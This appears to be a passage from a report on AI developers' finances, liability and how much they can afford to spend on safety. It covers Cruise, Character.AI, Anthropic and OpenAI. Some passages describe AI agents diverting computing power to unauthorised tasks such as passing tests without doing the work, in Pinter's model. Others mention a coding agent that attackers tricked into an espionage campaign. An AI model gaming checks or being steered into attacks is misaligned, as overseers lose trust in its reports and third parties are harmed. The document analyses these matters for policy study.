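Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed Cruise had withheld video of the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had played the full video to officials, or tried to, but had not mentioned the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and hostility toward regulators. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff.

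Cruise reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million, and its fines came to about $2 million. Together these were less than two days of its ordinary operating loss, which was about $2.7 billion in 2023. The suspension did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer carry passengers or show its owner that the business would ever earn money.

The accident was only one reason Cruise closed. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, and profits were still a long way off. It kept funding Cruise for more than a year after the accident, providing another $850 million in mid-2024. When it gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, it cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their driverless-car company, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable accident, so General Motors might eventually have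 closed Cruise even if the accident hadn't happened.

The accident probably brought that decision forward. It also helped Cruise's main rival, Waymo, which kept its permits and expanded while Cruise's cars were off the road. A company can therefore lose its place in the market through a careless release as well, the same loss that proponents of the competitive argument blame on caution.

### A lawsuit that could have cost more than Anthropic had

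Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books while collecting material for its models. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that training on books was lawful but that building a library from pirated copies was not. In July he allowed authors to sue as a class, and a trial was due in December.

American law sets damages of at least $750 per work in most cases, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. At seven million works, the minimum would have been $5.25 billion, about a year of revenue at the rate Anthropic was then earning, and the maximum would have exceeded a trillion dollars. Anthropic told the appeals court that it faced potential damages of hundreds of billions of dollars and heavy pressure to settle. It was asking the court to overturn the class ruling, so it had a reason to stress the danger. The final list, which excluded duplicates and ineligible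 books, had about 482,000 works, so the maximum was about $72 billion.

Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, to be paid in instalments. That month it also announced raising $13 billion from investors. The settlement used up about 12% of that money, whereas the maximum award would have been more than five times the $13 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, the whole settlement equalled about eight days of Anthropic's sales.

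So a single court ruling briefly put Anthropic, one of the leading developers, at risk of a loss it could not have paid. It survived because the authors were willing to settle and investors were still keen to fund it. The case is weaker evidence for safety spending, because the damages came from how Anthropic obtained books, not from releasing a model. Anthropic could have prevented them by buying the books, and testing for dangerous abilities would not have helped.

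### Character.AI's lawsuits and its costs

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, looks at first like the clearest example of an AI company destroyed by harm to its users. In 2024, a Florida mother sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families followed, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the company said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Early in 2026, it agreed to settle five of the families' cases. Kentucky sued it that January, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. Character.AI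 filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026.

The company's finances make the lawsuits look less decisive. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from a court declaration by the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, as reported by the news site 404 Media. From January to August 2026, Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its total monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. At that rate of spending, it would have been about $4 million short even in its best month for revenue, before any legal costs.

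By August, Character.ai was losing $8–9 million a month. If spending on computing and staff was then near its average for the year, legal costs could explain at most about half of that loss, and probably less, because that half also includes rent, other bills and any fall in revenue from its peak. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said in its filings that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but that its business was unsustainable even without them.

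The company had other problems too. Its two founders went back to Google in August 2024, a couple of months before the Florida lawsuit. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reported that the company was already looking for a buyer or new capital in 2025. Bot Mutiny adds that many employees left because they doubted the company would last. Industry-wide demand for such products was not the problem. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts the mobile revenue of AI companion apps at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure three years earlier.

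The lawsuits may still have determined when the company failed, or whether anyone would rescue it. An investor who might have covered a few more years of losses had less reason to do so with an unknown number of claims pending. The harm itself could have reduced income, and so could the late safety measures that followed the lawsuits, since the service was popular with teenagers and gave up much of what it offered them.

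*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that a buyer offered just over $32 million for the platform and that Disney offered $20 million for a licence and some other assets. A court was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8. The two bids total about 5% of the $1 billion valuation investors gave Character.AI in 2023. The chatbots are likely to continue under the new owner, but the company will have ended in a distress sale.

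### When the possible loss is too large to deploy at all

In these cases companies deployed first and suffered the losses afterwards. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that sees the possible loss coming and decides how much AI to use. The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on defending it, d, to maximise

profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] · λαθ − d.

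The first term is what the firm earns from AI, which grows with the AI's capability, θ, and the firm's readiness, μ (how well its staff and procedures can use AI). The second is the growing cost of reorganising work around AI. The third is the expected loss from a security breach. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance that an attack succeeds, and λαθ is the damage if it does, where λ measures how severe a breach is for this firm. The last term is the spending on defence.

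Choi limits the model to firms that give more capable systems more access, for instance to customer records or payment systems. In these firms, damage grows with capability. A firm that gives each system only the access its task requires can largely avoid this increase in damage.

If λθ is above 1, the firm's best choice is to spend √(λθ) − 1 on defence for each unit of AI it deploys. Its best level of deployment is then

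α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ),

or zero if that is negative. If λθ is 1 or less, defence is not worth paying for and the best deployment is μ + θ(1 − λ). For a firm with a readiness of 1, the formulas give these levels.

| Capability of the AI (θ) | No breach losses | Mild losses (λ = 0.5) | Serious losses (λ = 1.5) | Severe losses (λ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
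| 6 | 7.00 | 4.54 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 11.00 | 7.53 | 4.25 | 1.05 |

When losses are serious, a firm that upgrades its AI from a capability of 0.25 to 1.5 should use less of it, because the possible damage grows faster than the benefit. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. It disappears once the AI is capable enough, or if the firm can reduce λ to 1 or less.

Deployment can fall to zero when λ reaches μ + 1, which is 2 for the firm in the table. The formula gives zero only over a middle range of capability, although Choi writes that a firm with λ this high shuts down AI deployment altogether. With λ = 3, the range runs from about 0.5 to 7.5. Below it the AI has too little access to do much damage, and above it deployment earns enough to justify the risk.

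The model supports the idea that safety work can pay for itself. At a capability of 6, cutting λ from 1.5 to 0.5 more than doubles the best level of deployment and raises profit about fivefold. These figures exclude the cost of reducing λ, and Choi expects better containment to become steadily more expensive.

The firm in Choi's model uses AI in a business that exists without it, so the firm gains and loses nothing by not deploying AI. An AI developer that deploys nothing has no income but still has to pay for its computing power. In the middle range, the developer would lose money whether or not it released its AI, and could survive only by making losses less severe, making the AI more useful or finding investors willing to wait. Choi's model also leaves out reserves and bankruptcy. Choi assumes the firm cares only about average profit, and notes that a firm that dislikes risk would hold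 back more.

### What happens when firms can insure

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulates 300 firms in 11 industries over 300 days. Each firm started with a cash reserve equal to 30% of its assets and went bankrupt if its cash fell below zero. Every three days, firms could buy AI services from one of four vendors. In half of the runs, they could also buy insurance against losses caused by AI. A language model, Qwen3-8B, made each firm's decisions.

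To generate losses, the researchers had an AI agent carry out more than 68,000 office tasks, such as cleaning up files and updating records, in a closed test environment. A program checked the results for errors and forbidden actions, and the researchers converted these into financial losses using fixed rules, which multiplied the cost of the most serious failures by up to thirteen. They ran the simulation three times with insurance and three times without, giving each pair of runs the same starting conditions and underlying risks.

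| Average over three runs | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that went bankrupt, out of 300 | 4.33 | 1.33 |
| Firms using AI at the end | 74.97% | 84.38% |
| Total capital at the end (index) | 101.85 | 103.86 |

Fewer firms failed when insurance was available, although more of them used AI. As a group, they paid $7.8 million in premiums and received $4.7 million in claims, but they still gained because the money arrived just after a large loss, when a firm might otherwise have run out of cash. Knight Capital was in much the same position in August 2012, with plenty of assets but too little cash.

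Over the three pairs of runs, 13 firms went bankrupt without insurance and 4 with it, a small difference in absolute terms. The size of every loss depended on conversion rules that the researchers chose. They also assumed that insured firms would be no more careless than uninsured ones. If real firms took less care once insured, the benefit would shrink.

In the simulation, the firms that use AI bear the losses, and the four vendors only collect fees. An AI developer is in the vendors' position, so the direct lesson for it is that customers who can insure themselves buy more AI. Timing also matters for a developer's own losses, since a reserve or an insurance policy helps only if it pays out before the bills are due. But a developer could not rely on insurance as these firms do, because a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, and insurers may refuse to cover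 that.

### Companies that had incidents and grew

A search for companies that failed after an accident will find some, but it will miss the many AI developers that had public incidents and kept growing. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic are three examples. In 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment details, and Italy blocked the service for about a month. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted praise of Hitler. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had tricked its coding agent into carrying out much of an espionage campaign, which Choi cites as a warning.

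Google was a defendant alongside Character.AI in the Florida case and joined in the settlement, with no visible effect on its finances. In August 2025 the parents of a California teenager sued OpenAI over his suicide, and OpenAI kept growing. Similar accusations were a serious burden for Character.AI, which was running out of money, but a minor one for Google and OpenAI.

A bankruptcy during a lawsuit also proves little about what caused the bankruptcy. Sullivan (2026), in *AI Voice Co. Files Ch. 7 Amid Actors' Copyright Suit*, reports that Lovo, which made software for generating voices, filed for liquidation while voice actors were suing it. The lawsuit may have ruined Lovo, or Lovo may have been failing already. Measuring how much incidents raise the risk of failure would require comparing the failure rates of companies that had them and similar companies that did not. Companies that fail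 from too much caution would be the hardest to count, because products that are never released rarely make the news.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that incidents usually kill AI companies, but it is weaker against the claim that a very large loss would. The incidents that developers have survived were small compared with their reserves, and Knight had survived smaller trading losses too. A good record over a few years also doesn't rule out a high risk. If ten developers each operated for four years without a ruinous loss, the chance of one could still be as high as 7% per developer per year, since a risk of that size would produce such a record about one time in twenty. That calculation assumes the risk stays constant, but developers are giving their models more access and more unsupervised work.

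## The view that a developer's own survival is the wrong limit

The arguments from competition and deployment losses both assume that a safety budget is about right if the company can survive it. Critics point out that a company can lose no more than it is worth, while a disaster caused by its model could cost other people many times as much. So a developer could choose the budget that best protects itself and still take far too much risk with everyone else's lives and property. The critics think the limit should depend on the harm a developer might cause, and that somebody outside the company should set it.

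### What a company's own losses leave out

Shareholders have limited liability. If their company fails, they lose only the value of their shares, and the company's victims can collect no more than the company has.

Suppose a new model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in harm. The expected harm is the chance multiplied by the harm, or $500 million. A company worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. It would have a financial reason to pay $40 million for a safeguard that removed the danger, but not $200 million, even though the safeguard would prevent $500 million of expected harm.

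Such a disaster also adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the ruin probability, which was 2.7% even with the safest budget in the earlier example. A developer that chose its budget based on ruin probability would focus on ordinary losses of around $15 billion and almost ignore the disaster.

The company might pay less than it can afford, because victims may be unable to prove which model harmed them. Trout adds that governments cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry fail, and a company that expects a bailout has even less to lose.

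Trout also discusses an exception from the economist T. Randolph Beard. A company that expects an accident to bankrupt it may spend freely on prevention, because the money would otherwise go to the victims. But this matters only if the accident is fairly likely. If the chance of bankruptcy is 1 in 10,000, each dollar spent on prevention still costs the owners 99.99 cents.

Managers care about more than money, and limited liability would not protect them from a catastrophe that killed everyone, so they have a strong personal reason to prevent one. But people who consider only their own lives and their families' will accept a larger risk than people who consider everyone's, especially if they expect to become very rich.

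### Which developers could pay $20 billion

In December 2025, Trout asked which developers would go bankrupt if they suddenly owed $20 billion. This figure is roughly the most insurers would cover for one company, not an estimate of how much harm AI could do. Trout's answers depended on what each developer was worth in 2025 and who backed it financially.

| Developer | Valuation Trout used | Could it have paid? |
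|---|---|---|
| Imbue, Mistral and Scale AI | About $1 billion, $6 billion and $13 billion | Probably not |
| Anthropic | About $60 billion | Probably not, unless investors put in more money |
| xAI | $80 billion | More likely, with Elon Musk's backing |
| OpenAI | $300 billion | Unclear, and dependent on its investors |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Trillions each | Almost certainly |

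Trout's estimate for Anthropic is now out of date. Anthropic's market value was roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), about 29 times the figure Trout used. A $20 billion liability would be about 1% of that value and a quarter of the $81 billion that investors paid in the offering. Anthropic's shares would probably fall sharply after an accident that led to such a claim, but the company could very likely pay. The estimate is more likely to hold for small developers. Character.AI attracted bids of only about $52 million in its bankruptcy.

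Higher valuations narrow the gap between a company's losses and the harm it causes but do not close it. In the $5 trillion example, a company worth $1.75 trillion would bear $175 million of the expected cost, or 35% of the total.

Trout was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay the damages it could owe, was not the industry's main problem. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies, OpenAI and xAI, each had to hold $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash at all times in case of an accident.

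### When fear of failure makes a company less careful

Trout thinks the race for customers matters more. Many AI startups lose a lot of money and have to keep growing to keep their investors. If growth stalls, they will probably close or be forced to sell to owners who will push harder. Their managers therefore worry more about falling behind than about a lawsuit over a disaster that may never happen. Trout argues that this fear, like the fear of poor profits in Evans and Gilpatric's work, adds to the pressure of the race and further reduces care against rare disasters. Customers' demand for fewer everyday mistakes does little to offset this, because customers cannot see whether a developer has made a catastrophe less likely.

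As evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks, Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's closure of its team on controlling future superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. This evidence fits the argument but does not show that fear of failure caused the neglect, because a well-funded developer might have made the same choices. Trout, who recommends that governments require developers to buy insurance, works for a company that insures AI.

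Fear of failure can also produce caution. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study a decision-maker that gains or loses resources with each choice and has to stop when they run out. It tries to maximize its total gain over a fixed number of rounds. If a loss exceeds its remaining resources, it loses only those resources and whatever it could have gained in later rounds.

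Their example is a chatbot that may exhaust its user's patience. If the numbers stand for billions of dollars, the example describes a developer that has $10 billion left and must choose among three ways to release a model.

| Release | Possible results | True average | Average for a developer with 10 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Always gains 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 90% chance of gaining 10, 10% chance of losing 20 | 7 | 8 |
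| Reckless | 95% chance of gaining 10, 5% chance of losing 100 | 4.5 | 9 |

If this is the developer's last release, the reckless option serves it best. Either bad result would cost it the same $10 billion, and the reckless release is half as likely to go wrong. The other $90 billion of the loss falls on others. The developer would make the same choice with any reserve below $50 billion.

A developer with the same small reserve but a long future would choose the restricted release, because failure would cost it all its later income. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found that their decision-maker stopped choosing the risky option once the number of rounds it planned for passed a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200. With a large enough reserve, it chose the option with the highest true average, which in this example is the ordinary release.

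A struggling startup that would be cautious if it expected to be in business for decades may be careless if it has six months of cash left. Even a rich developer may act as though it had a short future if it believes the next two years will decide the race. The comparison with companies is only an analogy, because Jarne Ornia and colleagues study AI agents that know the odds and calculate perfectly.

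Their results also suggest that larger fines may not help. Raising the reckless release's possible loss from $100 billion to $1 trillion changes nothing for a developer with $10 billion. Rewarding the restricted release would work, but only if it earned the developer more than $9 billion instead of $1 billion. No reserve, however large, makes a developer count harm it would never have to pay for. The ordinary release is best for a rich developer only because the table leaves out such harm.

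### Losses that all firms share

Firms can ignore harm even if every one of them could pay its debts. For example, 1,000 firms might stand to share a $10 trillion loss equally. A shortcut saves one firm $1 million but raises the chance of the loss by one in a million. This adds $10 million to the total expected loss, but the firm bears only $10,000 of that, so it gains by taking the shortcut. If all 1,000 firms do the same, each saves $1 million but bears an expected cost of $10 million.

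Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, puts a problem of this kind into a model of a whole economy. Firms give computing power to AI agents, which may divert some of it to tasks nobody wanted, such as passing a test without doing the work. If the agents divert an amount X in total, the probability of a loss that hits every firm is

q = 1 − exp(−ξX),

where ξ measures how quickly the danger grows. Each firm is too small to change q noticeably. Its owners allow for the danger when they decide how much AI to buy, but ignore what their own purchase adds to it.

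Markets partly restrain the agents, because the agents value their firms' profits as well as their unauthorised tasks. When they divert more computing power, less useful AI work gets done, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining hour of useful AI work then earns more, which draws the agents back to it. But the danger of a common loss weakens this effect, because the loss would reduce profits but not the agents' reward for unauthorised tasks.

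In one of Pinter's numerical examples, the same economy can settle with AI agents diverting either about 3% or about 87% of computing power. The formula gives a probability of common loss of about 14% in the first case and 99% in the second, and that loss would destroy 99% of output. Pinter chose these numbers to show that both outcomes are possible, not to predict either. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their central answers implied fairly little diversion for now, but an AI model's guess is weak evidence about how AI agents will behave.

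The model does not support a simple tax on AI. With one industry, firms can buy too much AI, and people would then be better off if all firms bought slightly less. With two industries, the result can reverse. In Pinter's example, a small charge on AI helps in one industry and does harm in the other. More checking of AI agents by every firm does not necessarily help either, because it can raise wages and make useful AI work less profitable. Moving some money from buying AI to checking it can help.

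Trout describes how the American nuclear industry dealt with a shared danger itself. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, plant operators realised that one careless company could turn the public against all of them, so they set up a body to inspect one another's plants. The industry's jointly owned insurer requires membership of that body and uses its inspections to set premiums.

Trout wants something similar for AI, a law requiring leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own together. Developers would pay regular premiums for the risk of a rare disaster, and the insurer would have no stake in which of them won the race. Its inspections would probably matter more than its payouts, since $20 billion would cover only 0.4% of a $5 trillion loss and no insurer could compensate anyone for human extinction.

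### What prevention is worth to everyone

How much to spend on preventing a catastrophe depends heavily on whether the calculation includes everyone it could kill. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that US government agencies use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US output per person, about $85,000 a year.

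By the same method, if the 1-in-10,000 disaster in the earlier example would kill everyone, avoiding it is worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion for the United States alone. To the company worth $500 billion, avoiding it is still worth only $50 million.

The right amount to spend on avoiding a danger depends on both the value of avoiding it and how well the spending is likely to work. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone over about a decade. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. If people value only the lives of those alive today, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If they also care about one future generation of the same size, the best amount rises to 29.5%.

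Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of them. In the remaining third it was nearly always zero, because the danger was small or spending did little to reduce it. Approximately, any spending is worthwhile only if

ξ × T × W > 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate (a different quantity from Pinter's ξ), T is the number of years available, and W is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case, this gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending worked only a fifth as well, the result would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero. The case for an enormous safety budget therefore depends on how well safety work reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

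Even 1% of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than four times Anthropic's annualized sales in the third quarter of 2026. A developer that tried to pay for this alone would soon go bankrupt. Jones asks how much a whole society should spend, and ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

### A ceiling on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has proposed a direct limit on how much existential risk each leading company may create, for example 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out what a similar limit would require.

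Gan reuses the 18-month scenario from the paper on computing power, with its 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and adds a risk ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.9% for all three together. No stage of development may be delayed by more than 12 months, because a longer delay might let a foreign rival catch up.

Without any safety research, the hazard from just operating the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve it about 5.8 times, since 2 to the power of 5.8 is roughly 57. If developers used all their computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them together 17.2 months. Developers have at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. So they can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes.

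That is a minimum, because developers also need computing power to build the model. Gan suggests that they spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then develop AI at the original pace. By then they would have four times as much computing power, so development would take an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. This plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly 69%, it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Gan does not know whether any plan would meet both limits if productivity is between 57% and 69% of what was assumed.

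Under this plan, customers would get no AI services for 30 months. Gan calculates that they would lose only 13% of the services' value over five years, because the services become much more valuable later. But the developer would have no sales during those 30 months, and it would go bankrupt while following the rule unless somebody else paid its bills. Gan's model leaves out the developer's cash, so it doesn't account for this.

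If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a milder plan is enough to keep the chance of catastrophe at the same 8%. Developers would do only safety research for 7.5 months, then use about 39% of their computing power to serve customers. Customers would still lose about half the value of AI services in the first two years, but only 4.1% over five years.

A ceiling on risk makes developers wait if safety research is less productive than expected. Gan finds that the delay grows from 12 months to 25 if the research is half as productive as assumed, and to 52 if it is a quarter as productive. A rule that fixed the share of computing power devoted to safety would keep development on schedule but leave everyone in more danger. Critics who want outside limits have to decide whether developers or the public should bear this uncertainty.

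All these figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments about the danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% and everything else stayed the same, the final hazard would be about 12 times the ceiling and the minimum research time about 10.5 months. Assessors would also have to estimate a monthly hazard that nobody knows how to measure. The ceiling alone is a weak guarantee, since a hazard that stayed at 4.9% a month for all 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe.

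Extra computing power for safety has to come from customers or from research into stronger models. Using the earlier paper's model, Gan finds that the better source depends on how much of research's computing power can go to customers once the strongest model is finished. If it can go straight to them, a delay would deprive them of a lot, so it is better to take the extra power from customers and finish on time. If much of it can't, some of the extra power should come from research as well. In Gan's main case, taking it only from customers is better if they would get more than 63.5% of all computing power afterwards.

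One leading developer's 2026 accounts suggest that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan finds that, because so much goes to research, cutting research would hurt customers less than cutting service, whatever happens afterwards. The developer might still prefer to cut service, even though that would reduce its income now, because cutting research would delay its next model and perhaps cause it to fall behind its competitors.

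### Whether a careful developer should let itself fail

A limit based on harm to other people can be too strict for a developer to survive. Some people conclude that a developer that puts safety first should be ready to go out of business, and should hold back a model it thinks is too dangerous to release even if its money runs out.

Some risks are still worth taking to keep a developer in business. If releasing the model would save a company worth $500 billion, that easily outweighs a 1-in-10,000 chance of $5 trillion in harm, which has an expected cost of $500 million. Letting the company fail would be better only if the chance exceeded 10%. The acceptable risk is much lower if the disaster could kill everyone. At Jones's value of life, saving the company would not justify even a 1-in-6,800 chance of killing all Americans, and a ceiling of 1% a month would be far too high. A company's market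 value is only a rough measure of what society would lose if it closed, since its customers also benefit from it and rivals could take over much of its work.

The usual reply is based on that last possibility. If a careful developer fails, its customers, staff and chips may go to less careful rivals, and the world may be in more danger than before. Suppose the rivals create twice as much danger for the same amount of business. The careful developer's failure then reduces the total danger only if less than half of its business moves to them. If the rivals are just as careful, its failure reduces the danger whenever some of the business disappears. Nobody has good estimates of how much more danger the rivals create or how much business would move to them, and a developer that wants to carry on is not a neutral judge of how careless its rivals are.

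Almost any developer can make the same argument, including one that wrongly believes it is the careful one. The developer also has to explain why it will be more careful later. If it cuts safety work today because a rival is six months behind, it may face a rival just as close when its models are much more dangerous. It might hope that AI will be doing much of the safety research by then, so that the same budget buys more protection, but AI would probably speed up the development of stronger models too.

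Several careful developers can be more dangerous than one. Trout describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which a harmful action becomes more likely as more well-meaning people can take it on their own. If each of five developers has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one of them will release it is 23%.

How a developer fails also matters. Character.AI's chatbots will probably continue under a new owner, and a bankrupt developer's most dangerous models could go to the highest bidder. A company close to bankruptcy may also become more careless, as the firms in Ohlrogge's study did. A developer that is willing to fail for the sake of safety should therefore stop operating while it still has enough money to guard its models and choose who takes them over.

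A ceiling on every developer would weaken the argument about rivals, because a company that took over the business would have to meet the same limit. But the ceiling would not bind developers in countries that refused to adopt it, which is why Gan's regulator can allow only 12 months of delay.

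## How much room developers' finances leave

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI could each spend another 5% of revenue on safety without running out of money much sooner. A long delay could cost them far more, because both have planned their spending around continued rapid sales growth. Anthropic has a huge reserve and roughly breaks even, while OpenAI spends far more than it earns and is having trouble raising money.

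### Anthropic's and OpenAI's finances

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the latest figures. OpenAI is still private. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) summarises what The Information and the Financial Times have learned about its finances, mostly from unnamed sources.

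| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.57 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Cash flow | Gained $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 | Expects to use $45 billion in 2026 |
| Cash and available credit | $146.6 billion at the end of September | Not public |
| Latest sale of shares | Raised at least $81 billion | Seeking $20 billion |

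Anthropic has used little of the money investors gave it. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion before its November share sale. The $146.6 billion in the table also includes a credit line. The share sale gave Anthropic more money, though perhaps less than $81 billion, because it planned for existing shareholders to sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds.

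Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter and also an "adjusted" profit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026), the adjusted figure leaves out $1.07 billion of pay in shares and $1.96 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Neither charge used cash. Adding both back to the loss gives a profit of $2.46 billion, or 15% of revenue.

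The adjusted margin in Anthropic's accounts for the quarter is 15%, which replaces the 11% given in some reports. Mowshowitz took the 11% from Bloomberg, along with a slightly lower revenue figure of $16.8 billion, a few days before Anthropic published the accounts.

The adjusted figure better indicates how long Anthropic's cash will last, but it makes the business look slightly stronger than it is. Staff accept shares as pay because they expect the shares to be worth a lot. If the share price fell far enough, Anthropic might have to offer more cash instead.

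The operating loss came mostly from a shortage of chips. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the quarter on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity ordered in advance. If it had cost 12% less, the company would have broken even.

OpenAI's position is much weaker. If it uses $45 billion a year, the $20 billion it is trying to raise would last just over five months. It also has other cash, which would extend its runway, but the amount is not public. It expects to use another $40 billion in 2027. In a July presentation, it projected that it would use $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, about fourteen times what it is now trying to raise.

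OpenAI first sought $30 billion, at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion, and lowered the target when too few investors were interested. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that investors disliked how fast the company was spending and how little it told them about its accounts. OpenAI also has no credit rating, which makes borrowing expensive.

OpenAI depends on investors to cover its losses, so its limit is what they will tolerate.

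### What more safety spending would cost

Spending another 5% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue on safety would cost about $0.85 billion a quarter, or $3.4 billion a year. It would have raised that quarter's operating loss to $1.4 billion and cut the adjusted margin from 15% to just under 10%. Shareholders would notice, but a year of the extra spending would use only about 2% of the company's cash and credit.

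If OpenAI spent another 5% of its revenue, about $0.5 billion a quarter, the $20 billion would run out about a week sooner. Missing its revenue forecast would matter much more. OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion next year, and if revenue came in 10% below that with costs unchanged, it would use about $50 billion instead of $40 billion. Investors who already think the company spends too much might still object to a larger safety budget, even though cutting that budget would do little to fix its finances.

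Anthropic might not need new money to spend more on safety. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, the company spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers. Moving about 8% of the research computing to safety would have increased safety spending by an amount equal to 5% of revenue, but it would have slowed progress on Anthropic's next models.

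Extra computing power for safety costs less if a developer plans for it early. Anthropic normally arranges long-term capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. A safety team that suddenly needs more chips, perhaps after an alarming test result, either pays the high short-term price or takes chips from another team.

Delay costs more than the extra safety spending. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. Putting off all of that growth for three months would have cost the company more than six times as much as the extra safety spending for the quarter.

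OpenAI would lose even more. To reach $105 billion in 2027, its revenue has to grow by about 30% a quarter from the third quarter's $10 billion. If this growth came three months late, revenue in 2027 would be about $81 billion. With costs unchanged, OpenAI would use about $64 billion of cash that year, $24 billion more than planned, and the $20 billion it is now seeking would not cover the difference.

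A delay to one model would probably hold back only part of a company's growth, since customers would keep using the older models. But the calculation also leaves out customers who switched to a rival and stayed there.

### Why cash overstates the room

Anthropic's adjusted profit comes to almost $10 billion a year, the same as the income in the earlier ruin example, and its reserve is nearly five times the example's $30 billion. With the example's invented losses, a reserve of that size would lower the ruin probability from 45.5% to 6.5% with no spending on prevention. But the model assumes the whole reserve is available to absorb losses, and Anthropic has already promised to spend far more than it has.

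Anthropic has roughly $895 billion of commitments, of which about $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Some of the contracts are "take-or-pay", so Anthropic pays for the capacity whether it uses it or not. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts with no fixed price.

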